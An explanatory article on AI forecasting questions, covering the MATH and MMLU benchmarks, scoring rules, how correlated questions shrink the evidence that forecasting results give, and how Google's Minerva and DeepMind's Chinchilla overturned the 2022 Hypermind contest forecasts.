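# Single AI breakthroughs that resolved many forecasting questions at once

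## How AI progress is turned into forecasting questions

Forecasting questions about artificial intelligence (AI) have people assign probabilities to measurable outcomes, such as how high the best system will score on a certain test by a certain date, or when a machine will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Since 2021, researchers have put many such questions to paid forecasters, AI experts and the public, and people have used the results to judge whose expectations about AI to trust.

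Much of the evidence comes from two online forecasting platforms and a tournament. Hypermind pays prize money for accurate forecasts. Metaculus lets anyone forecast and combines the answers into a crowd forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The experts knew one of the tournament's subjects well, and the superforecasters were generalists with a record of high accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. In all three, a single new AI model has at times settled several questions at once.

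### Two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU

Most of these questions use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems, usually in percent correct. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a test dataset, separate from the model's training data, and a metric that summarizes the model's answers as a number. The state of the art is the best score that any eligible system has reached by a given date.

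Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions and kept 5,000 for testing. In one problem, a boy has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. One pair is all yellow and six pairs have two different colours, so the answer is 7. The model is given no answer options. A program compares its final answer with the correct one, so good reasoning with a wrong result gets no credit.

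The best model in the 2021 paper scored 6.9%. Six university students, given an hour for 20 problems and no calculator, scored between 40% and 90%, and one of the two who scored 90% had won three Olympiad gold medals. The paper estimated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>. The paper concluded that real progress would need new algorithms, which gave its readers in 2021 reasonable grounds to forecast low scores.

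*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark that relies more on knowledge. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In one medical question, surgeons remove a man's cancerous thyroid and tie off several bleeding vessels in his neck, after which his blood calcium falls. The model must pick the damaged vessel from four options. The answer is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, which supplies the glands that regulate calcium.

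Random guessing on questions with four options scores 25% on average. The smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better, while the largest scored 43.9%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The paper estimated expert level at about 89.8%, using strong candidates' exam results where they were available and educated guesses for the other subjects.

### Writing and resolving a question

Even a seemingly precise question such as "What will be the best score on MATH by 30 June 2022?" leaves details open, such as whether a secret model counts and whether the model may use a calculator. Resolution, which means settling a question by its written criteria once the outcome is known, depends on these details.

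In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned questions from Hypermind on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks whose papers he had co-authored. The deadlines were 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reproduces the MMLU criteria, under which the answer is the highest score any eligible model has achieved by the deadline. Models trained specifically on MMLU data are ineligible. Unreleased models are eligible, but the score must have been reported in a paper or through a laboratory's official channel. Doubtful cases are settled using a public leaderboard. The MATH criteria, which appear in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, let a model write out intermediate steps and allow any training that avoids the test problems. Steinhardt decides doubtful cases.

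Even questions written this carefully left room for dispute. In the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), a reader pointed to a new MATH score of 84.3% that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had achieved with a tool that runs code. The reader could find nothing in the Metaculus text that ruled it out. Another commenter replied that the questions had always assumed no calculator, and cited an early 2022 comment under a different Metaculus question. The objection was reasonable, since a short script can try a thousand candidate answers to a contest problem and so bypass the reasoning that MATH is meant to test. But a forecaster who had read only the question would not have known about this assumption. Steinhardt also excluded a technique that had raised MATH accuracy by about ten points, because its developers had trained on data that the rules forbade. Forecasters therefore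 have to predict the best score that is both reported and allowed by the rules. A laboratory may have a much stronger model for months without reporting its score, which gives its staff information that other forecasters lack.

### Forecasts and how to score them

The simplest answer to such a question is a point forecast, a single number such as 13%. This doesn't show how surprised the forecaster would be by 20% or 50%, so platforms usually ask for a full probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among all the possible scores.

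Percentiles describe where a value falls in that distribution. In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast the best MATH score for June 2023, and the result landed at his 41st percentile, meaning he had put 41% of his probability on lower scores. The 50th percentile, or median, is commonly the headline forecast. A 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and the forecaster expects the true value to fall inside it nine times out of ten. One miss in ten is therefore expected, but several misses on the same side look much worse unless one event caused them all.

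A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to "some system will pass 50% on MATH by June". The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if this happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

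The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and here higher is better. The same 80% earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability given to "yes" | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log, if yes | Log, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
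| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but a log score can be arbitrarily bad, so one badly overconfident answer can ruin an otherwise good record.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why this matters with the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest forecast of 17% would average 0.72, and a dishonest forecast of 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast scores better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

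For a numerical question such as a benchmark record, the log score is the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability distribution at the true value. Suppose one forecaster spreads belief evenly between 10% and 20%, and another spreads it evenly between 0% and 100%. The heights are 0.1 and 0.01 per percentage point. If the record is 15%, the first forecaster scores −2.3 and the second −4.6, so the narrower forecast scores better. If the record is 50%, the second still scores −4.6, but the first scores minus infinity because they gave that value no probability. Metaculus prevents infinite penalties by mixing a small amount of uniform probability into every forecast.

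Metaculus also ranks people by a Peer score, the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so they are useful for comparing forecasters but can't be used to detect a miss that the whole crowd shared.

### How one release can settle several questions

Questions about the same benchmark on successive dates are the most closely linked. The record for June 2023 cannot be lower than the record for June 2022, because every earlier score still counts. Suppose a forecaster expects 15%, 25%, 35% and 50% at four yearly deadlines, and a model scores 50% before the first. The first forecast is far too low. The second and third are already too low as well, and further progress can only increase the error. The fourth has been reached three years early and will probably also end up too low. Minerva, a Google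 model, had much the same effect on the MATH forecasts in June 2022.

The effect is even stronger for yes-or-no questions. If the questions ask whether any system will reach 50% by 2023, by 2024 and by 2025, one score of 50% resolves all three as yes on the same day, while each can resolve as no only at its own deadline. A forecaster could exploit this by forecasting yes with near-certainty at the start, when only a yes can arrive, and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus removes this incentive by averaging scores over the whole planned life of a question and counting zero for the time after an early resolution.

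Records only rise, except when an organiser removes a score that broke the rules. This rule affects only forecasts made before the jump. Someone who updates afterwards starts from the new record, so the next year's result is partly a new test.

Several platforms may also ask about the same outcome. Metaculus copied Steinhardt's questions with the note that they "should resolve identically" to Hypermind's. The XPT asked for the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030. Barnett (2021), in *AI Performance on MATH Dataset Before 2025*, had already asked Metaculus users for the best MATH score by 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. This overlap helps compare crowds, since they forecast the same outcome. It adds nothing to the case that AI progress outran expectations in general, because three crowds that missed the same MATH score were all surprised by one result.

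Other questions pair an easy version of a task with a hard one. Sometimes success on the hard version logically guarantees success on the easy one, since a system that passes 80% on a benchmark has also passed 50%. More often the link is empirical. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes 45 practice problems for an American competition that are harder than the top difficulty level of MATH and easier than FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely demanding problems. A model that does well on FrontierMath will almost certainly do well on the other two, but doing well on an easier benchmark is much weaker evidence that a model will do well on a harder one.

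The loosest link is between different benchmarks used to test the same model. Both records in June 2023 came from GPT-4. One team trained it further on mathematics to set the MATH record, and OpenAI set the MMLU record with only five worked examples in the prompt. A later example appears in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 55.0% to 71.7%. Epoch AI suggests that scores on such tests may move together because they reflect one underlying capability.

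That seems right as a tendency, but individual results can still differ. Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU, where the result fell at his 66th percentile, even though GPT-4 had set both records. Questions about two benchmarks whose records were set by the same model therefore provide more information than asking about one benchmark twice, but less than two unrelated questions.

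Metaculus may change the weight of a tournament question that correlates strongly with others in the tournament. Its prize formula also relies on questions being independent. A forecaster's share of the prize money grows with the square of their total Peer score, a method Metaculus describes as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring rewards large totals more than proportionally, which tempts people to gamble. These gambles mostly cancel out over many unrelated questions, but a bold bet on one big release can win or lose on every linked question at once.

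A forecaster in 2021 might have expected rapid progress in mathematics and answered the MATH question for four deadlines on two platforms. If a strong model arrived in the first year, she would have beaten the crowd on all eight questions. She may have understood something about language models that the crowd had missed, or she may expect rapid progress in everything and have been right this once. Similarly, a forecaster who missed all eight may only have been unlucky. Their scores may not show whether either was skilled, because all eight results could reflect a single lucky or unlucky call.

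## How much evidence one shared surprise provides

A simple statistical model shows how much evidence of skill eight linked questions can provide. It splits the surprise in each outcome, meaning the gap between what happened and what people expected, into two parts. One part comes from general AI progress, a common factor that pushes every outcome in the same direction. The other comes from something specific to that question, such as a laboratory's decision to spend heavily on competition mathematics.

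With every surprise on the same scale (a variance of 1), the model is:

surprise on question *i* = √*r* × *F* + √(1 − *r*) × *E*<sub>*i*</sub>

*F* is the common factor, *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the part specific to question *i*, and all of these variables are independent of each other. Any two surprises then have correlation *r*, which ranges from 0, where the questions have nothing in common, to 1, where they are the same question asked several times. At *r* = 0.8, the common factor accounts for 80% of the variance in each outcome.

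### The effective number of questions

Averaging over many questions cancels out their separate parts but leaves the common factor untouched. The average of *n* surprises has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *k* independent surprises has a variance of 1/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of questions, the number of independent questions that would carry as much evidence as the correlated set:

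effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For eight questions at *r* = 0.8, this is 8/6.6, or about 1.2.

Researchers who study people in groups use the same correction. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the denominator as the "design effect", the factor by which a study must grow when it assigns whole seminar groups to a teaching method instead of individual students. Students in a group share a teacher, much as forecasting questions can share a model release. Most correlations in such studies lie between 0 and 0.2, and even a correlation of 0.2 removes most of the benefit of asking many questions:

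| Correlation *r* | 8 questions | 100 questions | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Questions about the same release provide at most as much evidence as 1/*r* independent questions, where *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. Adding more of them therefore soon provides little new evidence, while questions about a different release still do. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which questions fall into blocks, with identical outcomes within each block and independent outcomes across blocks. Eighty questions then provide as much evidence as ten independent questions if they cover ten separate breakthroughs, but only as much as one if they all concern the same breakthrough.

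A moderate correlation between questions can be enough to make the best forecaster lose. In another example from Frongillo and colleagues, a large set of yes-or-no questions all have the same chance of resolving yes, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. The correct forecast for every question is therefore 50%. But if one rival forecasts 25% on every question and another forecasts 75%, the one whose number matches the actual chance will outscore the forecaster who said 50%, even though neither rival knew anything useful. The correlation between questions is only 0.25, so some resolve yes and others no, and a reader could not tell from these mixed results that a single random draw had decided the ranking.

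### Comparing two forecasters

When the aim is to find out which of two forecasters is better, *r* has to be the correlation between the differences in their scores. This can be quite unlike the correlation between the outcomes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out the difference for the Brier score. If A gives probability *a*, B gives *b*, and *x* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then A's Brier score minus B's is:

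(*a* − *x*)² − (*b* − *x*)² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b* − 2*x*)

Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative difference favours A. When a question resolves yes, the result always helps whoever gave the higher probability. If A gave the higher probability on two questions, the two score differences are exactly as correlated as the two outcomes. If A gave the higher probability on one question and the lower on the other, the correlation keeps its size but changes sign, because a surprise that helps A on one question hurts A on the other.

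Suppose eight questions have equal chances of yes, a correlation of 0.8 between outcomes, and disagreements of the same size. If A is higher on all eight, the effective number is the 1.2 calculated above. If A is higher on six and lower on two, the average correlation between score differences falls to 0.11, and the effective number rises to 4.4. With an even split of four and four, the average correlation is −0.11 and the effective number is 40. This exceeds the number of questions because the common factor cancels out completely, leaving only the small separate parts as noise.

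A comparison between two forecasters is therefore most informative when each is more optimistic than the other on some of the questions. In disagreements about AI, one forecaster is often more optimistic throughout. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. A forecaster who is more optimistic than a rival on every question will do better on all of them if progress is unexpectedly fast, and worse on all of them if it is slow.

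### Ten questions about one breakthrough

Suppose ten questions will all resolve yes if a certain breakthrough happens and no otherwise. Forecaster A gives each question a 30% chance of resolving yes, and forecaster B gives each 10%.

| Brier score on each question | A (30%) | B (10%) | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough comes | 0.49 | 0.81 | A, by 0.32 |
| It does not come | 0.09 | 0.01 | B, by 0.08 |

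If the true chance of the breakthrough is *p*, A has the better expected score only when 0.32*p* is greater than 0.08(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 20%. By MacKay's formula, the break-even point is halfway between any two forecasts, so the forecaster closer to the true chance has the better expected score. But the actual score depends on whether the breakthrough happens, so the forecaster further from the true chance can still score better.

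If the breakthrough comes, the likelihood ratio is the probability A gave it divided by the probability B gave it, which for a single question is 0.3/0.1 = 3. Ratios for independent questions multiply, so ten such questions give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049. If all ten questions depend entirely on the same event, the ratio is still 3.

| Outcome | Ratio for ten independent questions | Ratio for one event |
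|---|---|---|
| All yes | 59,049 in favour of A | 3 in favour of A |
| All no | 12.3 in favour of B | 1.3 in favour of B |

An observer who began with no preference between the two forecasts would be 75% confident in A's after a ratio of 3, and 99.998% confident after a ratio of 59,049. The larger figure is wrong here because it treats the questions as independent, which neither forecaster believed. If B had believed it, B's probability of ten yeses would have been 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. B knew that the questions would all resolve the same way and gave ten yeses a probability of 10%. Forecasting platforms usually ask for a probability on each question, not the probability that several resolve the same way, so anyone who scores the answers later has to decide how to count them. Anyone scoring four of the XPT's questions about AI faces the same decision.

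B may also have been exactly right. If the true chance was 10%, B's forecasts were better, with an expected Brier score of 0.09 against A's 0.13, but B still had a 10% chance of losing by 0.32 on every question. With ten independent questions, each with a 10% chance of yes, A would come out ahead if three or more resolved yes. That happens about 7% of the time, but A would almost never win by such a wide margin. With a hundred questions, A's chance of winning falls below 0.1% if they are independent but stays at 10% if they all depend on one breakthrough.

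Standard tests of significance can make the mistake worse. MacKay shows that if two equally good forecasters differ by 20 points on each of ten independent questions, their average score difference has a standard deviation of at most 0.2/√10, or 0.063. A's lead of 0.32 would then be five standard deviations, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. If the ten questions are one event, the limit on the standard deviation is 0.2, and the lead is only 1.6 standard deviations.

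A bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing questions and checks who leads in each, would be even more misleading. A's lead is identical on all ten questions, so A would win in every sample. Karger and colleagues note in *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI systems that make forecasts, that a model that is better by a constant amount on every question will pass such a test however small the amount. They acknowledge that their own tests assume independent questions, but expect little harm because the questions come from many subjects. This is reasonable for a set that includes French temperatures and chess ratings, but a tournament about AI progress lacks that variety.

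The problem grows with the number of forecasters. In a large field, someone will probably have given 90% to the breakthrough, and that person will come first if it happens, whether the true chance was 90% or 10%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) illustrates this with policy questions that depend on the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who treats one winner as certain has a better chance of topping the ranking than one who honestly averages over both possible winners, so the eventual leader is likely to be overconfident. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that being closer to the true probability can lower a forecaster's chance of finishing near the top.

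### How strongly benchmarks move together

Ten real forecasting questions about AI fall somewhere between ten copies of one event and ten unrelated events. Much of the evidence on how closely they are related comes from comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, assumes that a single number can summarize a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which is steeper when its problems are similar in difficulty. The expected score is:

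score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

In this model, one advance can produce surprises of very different sizes. Take three benchmarks with a slope of 4 and difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. An AI model with a capability of 2 scores about 98%, 50% and 2% on them. If capability rises by 0.5, close to the yearly pace that Ho and colleagues estimated for the best models, the scores rise to about 100%, 88% and 12%. The middle benchmark gains 38 points and the easy one less than 2, so a forecaster who had underestimated the common factor would be badly wrong about the middle benchmark but almost right about the easy one.

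The single number fits existing scores fairly well. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. There were consistent exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench.

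Direct comparisons between benchmarks also support this conclusion. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and found a median correlation of 0.73 between rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a subject raises the correlation only slightly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that the usual way of reporting results understates how closely benchmarks are related.

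Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Recent models are better at most things, so almost any two benchmarks will rank a 2020 model below a 2025 model. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score what the model's release date would predict. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on five benchmarks. After the subtraction, the average correlation was still 0.71, down from 0.82, and a single factor could still explain 77% of the variance, down from 90%. The correlation was 0.86 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 0.47 between GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

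Krakauer also found that the common factor weakened once laboratories began training models to reason at length before answering. It explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. These figures come from eight and four models respectively, so the decline may only reflect which models happened to have complete scores. The *ADELE technical blog* lists analyses that found one, two and three factors, and attributes the disagreement mainly to the choice of models and benchmarks.

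Why benchmarks move together also matters for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possible explanations. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. In the first case, an unexpected advance in mathematics should bring unexpected gains in programming too. In the second, it might bring none, although a general increase in spending could still raise both. Epoch AI found a smaller second factor, on which Claude models scored high, that combines strength in tasks requiring long sequences of actions with weakness in images and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for separate abilities. The evidence is slight because the factor was barely distinguishable from noise.

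### From correlated scores to correlated errors

These correlations describe whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, but the formula requires the correlation between forecasting errors, which describes whether a forecaster who underestimates progress on one benchmark will also underestimate it on another. Using *r* = 0.71 would give eight questions an effective number of 1.3, but that result would be based on the wrong correlation.

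The correlation between benchmark scores can differ widely from the correlation between forecast errors. Suppose the records on two benchmarks each rise by about 20 points a year, and the small departures from 20 are unrelated. Over four years the scores will be almost perfectly correlated, but a forecaster who knows the trend will predict most of the rise on both, and her remaining errors will be uncorrelated. Forecast errors can also be correlated when scores are not. Models released in the same month might rank in a different order on every benchmark, which gives a low correlation across models. A new training method could then lift all the scores far beyond what anyone had forecast, so the forecasts would all be too low.

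Different laboratories may also hold the records on different benchmarks. If Claude models are relatively weak at advanced mathematics, that weakness lowers the correlation between benchmark scores across models, but it doesn't necessarily lower the mathematics record, because another company's model can set it.

Direct evidence on forecast errors is scarce. The survey of forecasts for 2025 covered five benchmarks on which models' results are quite correlated, according to Epoch AI, but the median forecasts were wrong in both directions. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. They were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and within a point of the result on FrontierMath. Some causes were specific to one benchmark. Many respondents thought laboratories would avoid publishing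 high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny, and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks midway through the year.

These errors rule out the extreme view that all AI questions amount to one question. They can't establish how large *r* is, because one year provides only one draw of the common factor. If general progress in 2025 was close to what people expected, the errors would mostly reflect factors specific to each question, even if a larger surprise in another year would have moved all five together. Estimating *r* properly would require forecasts on the same kinds of questions over many years, and the contests began only in 2021.

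However, a precise value of *r* may not be necessary. If *r* were only 0.3, well below the correlations across models, eight questions on which the same forecaster was always more bullish would provide as much evidence as 2.6 independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation could not raise that number above 3.3.

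## Minerva and the 2022 results of the Hypermind contest

The four benchmark questions in Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest reached the first of their four yearly deadlines on 30 June 2022, and two of the results were far higher than the forecasters had expected. Steinhardt had described the contest the previous August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021). His research group commissioned six questions from Hypermind. Two compared the computing power that different countries and organisations put into AI, and the other four were each about the best score on a benchmark at each deadline.

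Those benchmarks included MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and Adversarial CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system still classifies small photographs correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

Forecasters could answer until the end of September 2021. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates, with more money for the later ones. Steinhardt put the average payout at about $80 per person for each benchmark. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for the first date, in 2022, or about $500 per question and $7 to $8 per person for each question.

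| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals, while the two vision results fell inside. Steinhardt concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than forecasters expected and robustness more slowly, which worried him. His conclusion about robustness rests on one benchmark and an error of less than four points. A simpler reading is that forecasters underestimated language models and did reasonably well on vision.

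Two misses out of four are weaker evidence of bad forecasting if a single advance caused both. With four well-calibrated 90% intervals, at least two will miss about 5% of the time if the intervals are independent, and about 11% of the time if MATH and MMLU always miss together.

### How Minerva raised the MATH record

The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started with PaLM, a general language model that Google had released in April 2022 in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments), almost all from scientific preprints and web pages containing mathematics. Tools that collect web text for training often strip out formulas, but the Minerva team kept them.

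Minerva also generated a worked solution before each answer, following four solved examples in its prompt. One MATH problem asks where a line parallel to *y* = 4*x* + 6 that passes through (5, 10) crosses the *y*-axis. Minerva kept the slope of 4, derived *y* = 4*x* − 10, and set *x* to zero to get the correct answer, −10.

To get the record score, the team had the largest model generate 64 solutions to every problem and submitted the most common final answer. Suppose that 20 of the 64 attempts at the line problem end in the correct answer, −10, and the other 44 are spread over many wrong answers. The most common answer is then −10, even though more than two-thirds of the attempts are wrong. This method works because wrong attempts seldom end in the same answer.

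| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column supports the warning in the 2021 MATH paper that larger models alone would not make much progress. Increasing the number of parameters more than 60-fold added only about 7 points. Training the largest model on mathematics added 25 points, and voting added another 17. The medium version of Minerva passed 40% with about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> parameters, whereas the trend in the 2021 paper had implied that reaching 40% would take 10<sup>35</sup>. Forecasters who trusted that paper were right about the effect of size but underestimated how soon someone would find a method that needed fewer parameters.

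Some of the methods Minerva used did not exist when the forecasters answered. The work that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for majority voting dates from 2022, after the contest had closed. But the contest's rules already let models write out intermediate steps, and training on more mathematics was an obvious thing to try. Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster who took part, accepted some of the blame, writing in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models.

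The score does not seem to come from memorised answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the medium model had solved most consistently across its attempts, searched the training web pages for them and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems, and accuracy showed no clear tendency to drop. After reading a sample of the medium model's solutions, they estimated that 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete steps, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. Removing the same 8% share of correct answers from the record score would still leave it at about 46%.

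### A different model set the MMLU record

Minerva did not contribute to the MMLU result. Its developers tested it only on the benchmark's science and mathematics subjects, 19 of the 57, so it had no overall score.

The record belonged to Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, a laboratory that was then Google's sister company. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported its score on 29 March, three months before the deadline. They had found that developers were making language models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Gopher had scored 60.0% on MMLU, and Chinchilla scored 67.6% (67.5% on the public leaderboard).

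On 8 December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed, DeepMind published a score for Gopher that was already above the 57.1% forecast for June 2022. Training and testing such a large model takes months, so some DeepMind staff may have known roughly how it scored while Hypermind's forecasters were still answering. Chinchilla then passed the 63.4% forecast for June 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues included both forecasts in the Chinchilla paper's table of results, so readers could see in March 2022 that the crowd had been too cautious.

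Chinchilla and Minerva improved for different reasons. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Minerva was built on PaLM, which had too little training text for its size by Chinchilla's standard. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* gives a rough estimate of what the two advances, which nobody had combined by the deadline, would achieve together. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects make up a third of the test, so using Minerva for them and Chinchilla for the rest would add 6.7 points and bring the total to 74.2%.

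The MATH and MMLU misses were therefore two technical surprises, from two teams, three months apart. But they shared a cause, because both teams belonged to large companies that were investing heavily in language models, and Lifland's mistake about easy improvements applied to both benchmarks. If the correlation between the two forecast errors was 0.5, which is only a guess, the two questions provide as much evidence as about 1.3 independent questions.

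### One score and four forecasts

The contest's MATH forecasts for the four dates were 12.7%, about 21%, about 31% and about 52%. Minerva scored 50.3%, above the first three forecasts and less than two percentage points below the last, three years early. By the next deadline the record was 69.6%, so the forecast for 2025 was also too low.

Chinchilla's score exceeded two of the MMLU forecasts in the same way. By 30 June 2022, results from two papers had therefore shown that at least five of the eight forecasts for the two language benchmarks were too low, although three of them were not yet due.

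The crowd's forecasts for MATH came closer to the truth than Steinhardt or Lifland did. In 2021, its forecast for 2025 had seemed the bold one. Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected 52% when the record was 6.9%, and wrote that the top of his own range might not have included 50%. Lifland also thought the crowd was too optimistic about MATH, and said that Steinhardt deferred to it too much.

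Hypermind collected new forecasts for 2023 in the summer of 2022. The median forecast for MATH rose from about 21% to 64.1%, as one paper led forecasters to abandon most of what they had believed about the benchmark.

### If Minerva had appeared a day later

Minerva's result came out barely in time to count in the contest. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, dates the paper to 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline, while Steinhardt wrote that the result came out on the deadline. The dates may differ only because of the delay between submitting a paper and its appearing online. Steinhardt had heard that the result came out so close to the deadline by coincidence.

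If the Minerva paper had missed the deadline, the record would have stayed at 6.9%, the score from the original 2021 paper. The median forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly double the true figure, and people would have said the crowd overestimated progress in mathematics.

The record depended heavily on what people chose to publish. For comparison, Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's newest public model, and it scored 19.1%, almost three times the published record. Anyone with access to the model could have run the test. An earlier team had tried davinci-002 on 90 MATH problems, too few to replace a score on the full test. The 19.1% score appeared in the Minerva paper, so it would have missed the deadline too.

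| Best result reported by the deadline | MATH record | The 12.7% forecast would have been |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 paper only | 6.9% | 5.8 points too high |
| A full test of davinci-002 | 19.1% | 6.4 points too low |
| Minerva without voting | 33.6% | 20.9 points too low |
| Minerva with voting | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |

The technology is almost the same in all four rows, but the rows differ in which tests someone ran and reported in time. That difference alone can make the same forecast far too pessimistic instead of too optimistic.

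However, a delay would have changed the conclusion only for 2022. Minerva would have counted towards the 2023 record, and the 2021 forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been about 49 points too low. Without Chinchilla, the MMLU record would have been Gopher's 60.0%, still 2.9 points above the forecast. The case that forecasters underestimated language models in 2021 would have looked weaker in July 2022 but recovered within a year.

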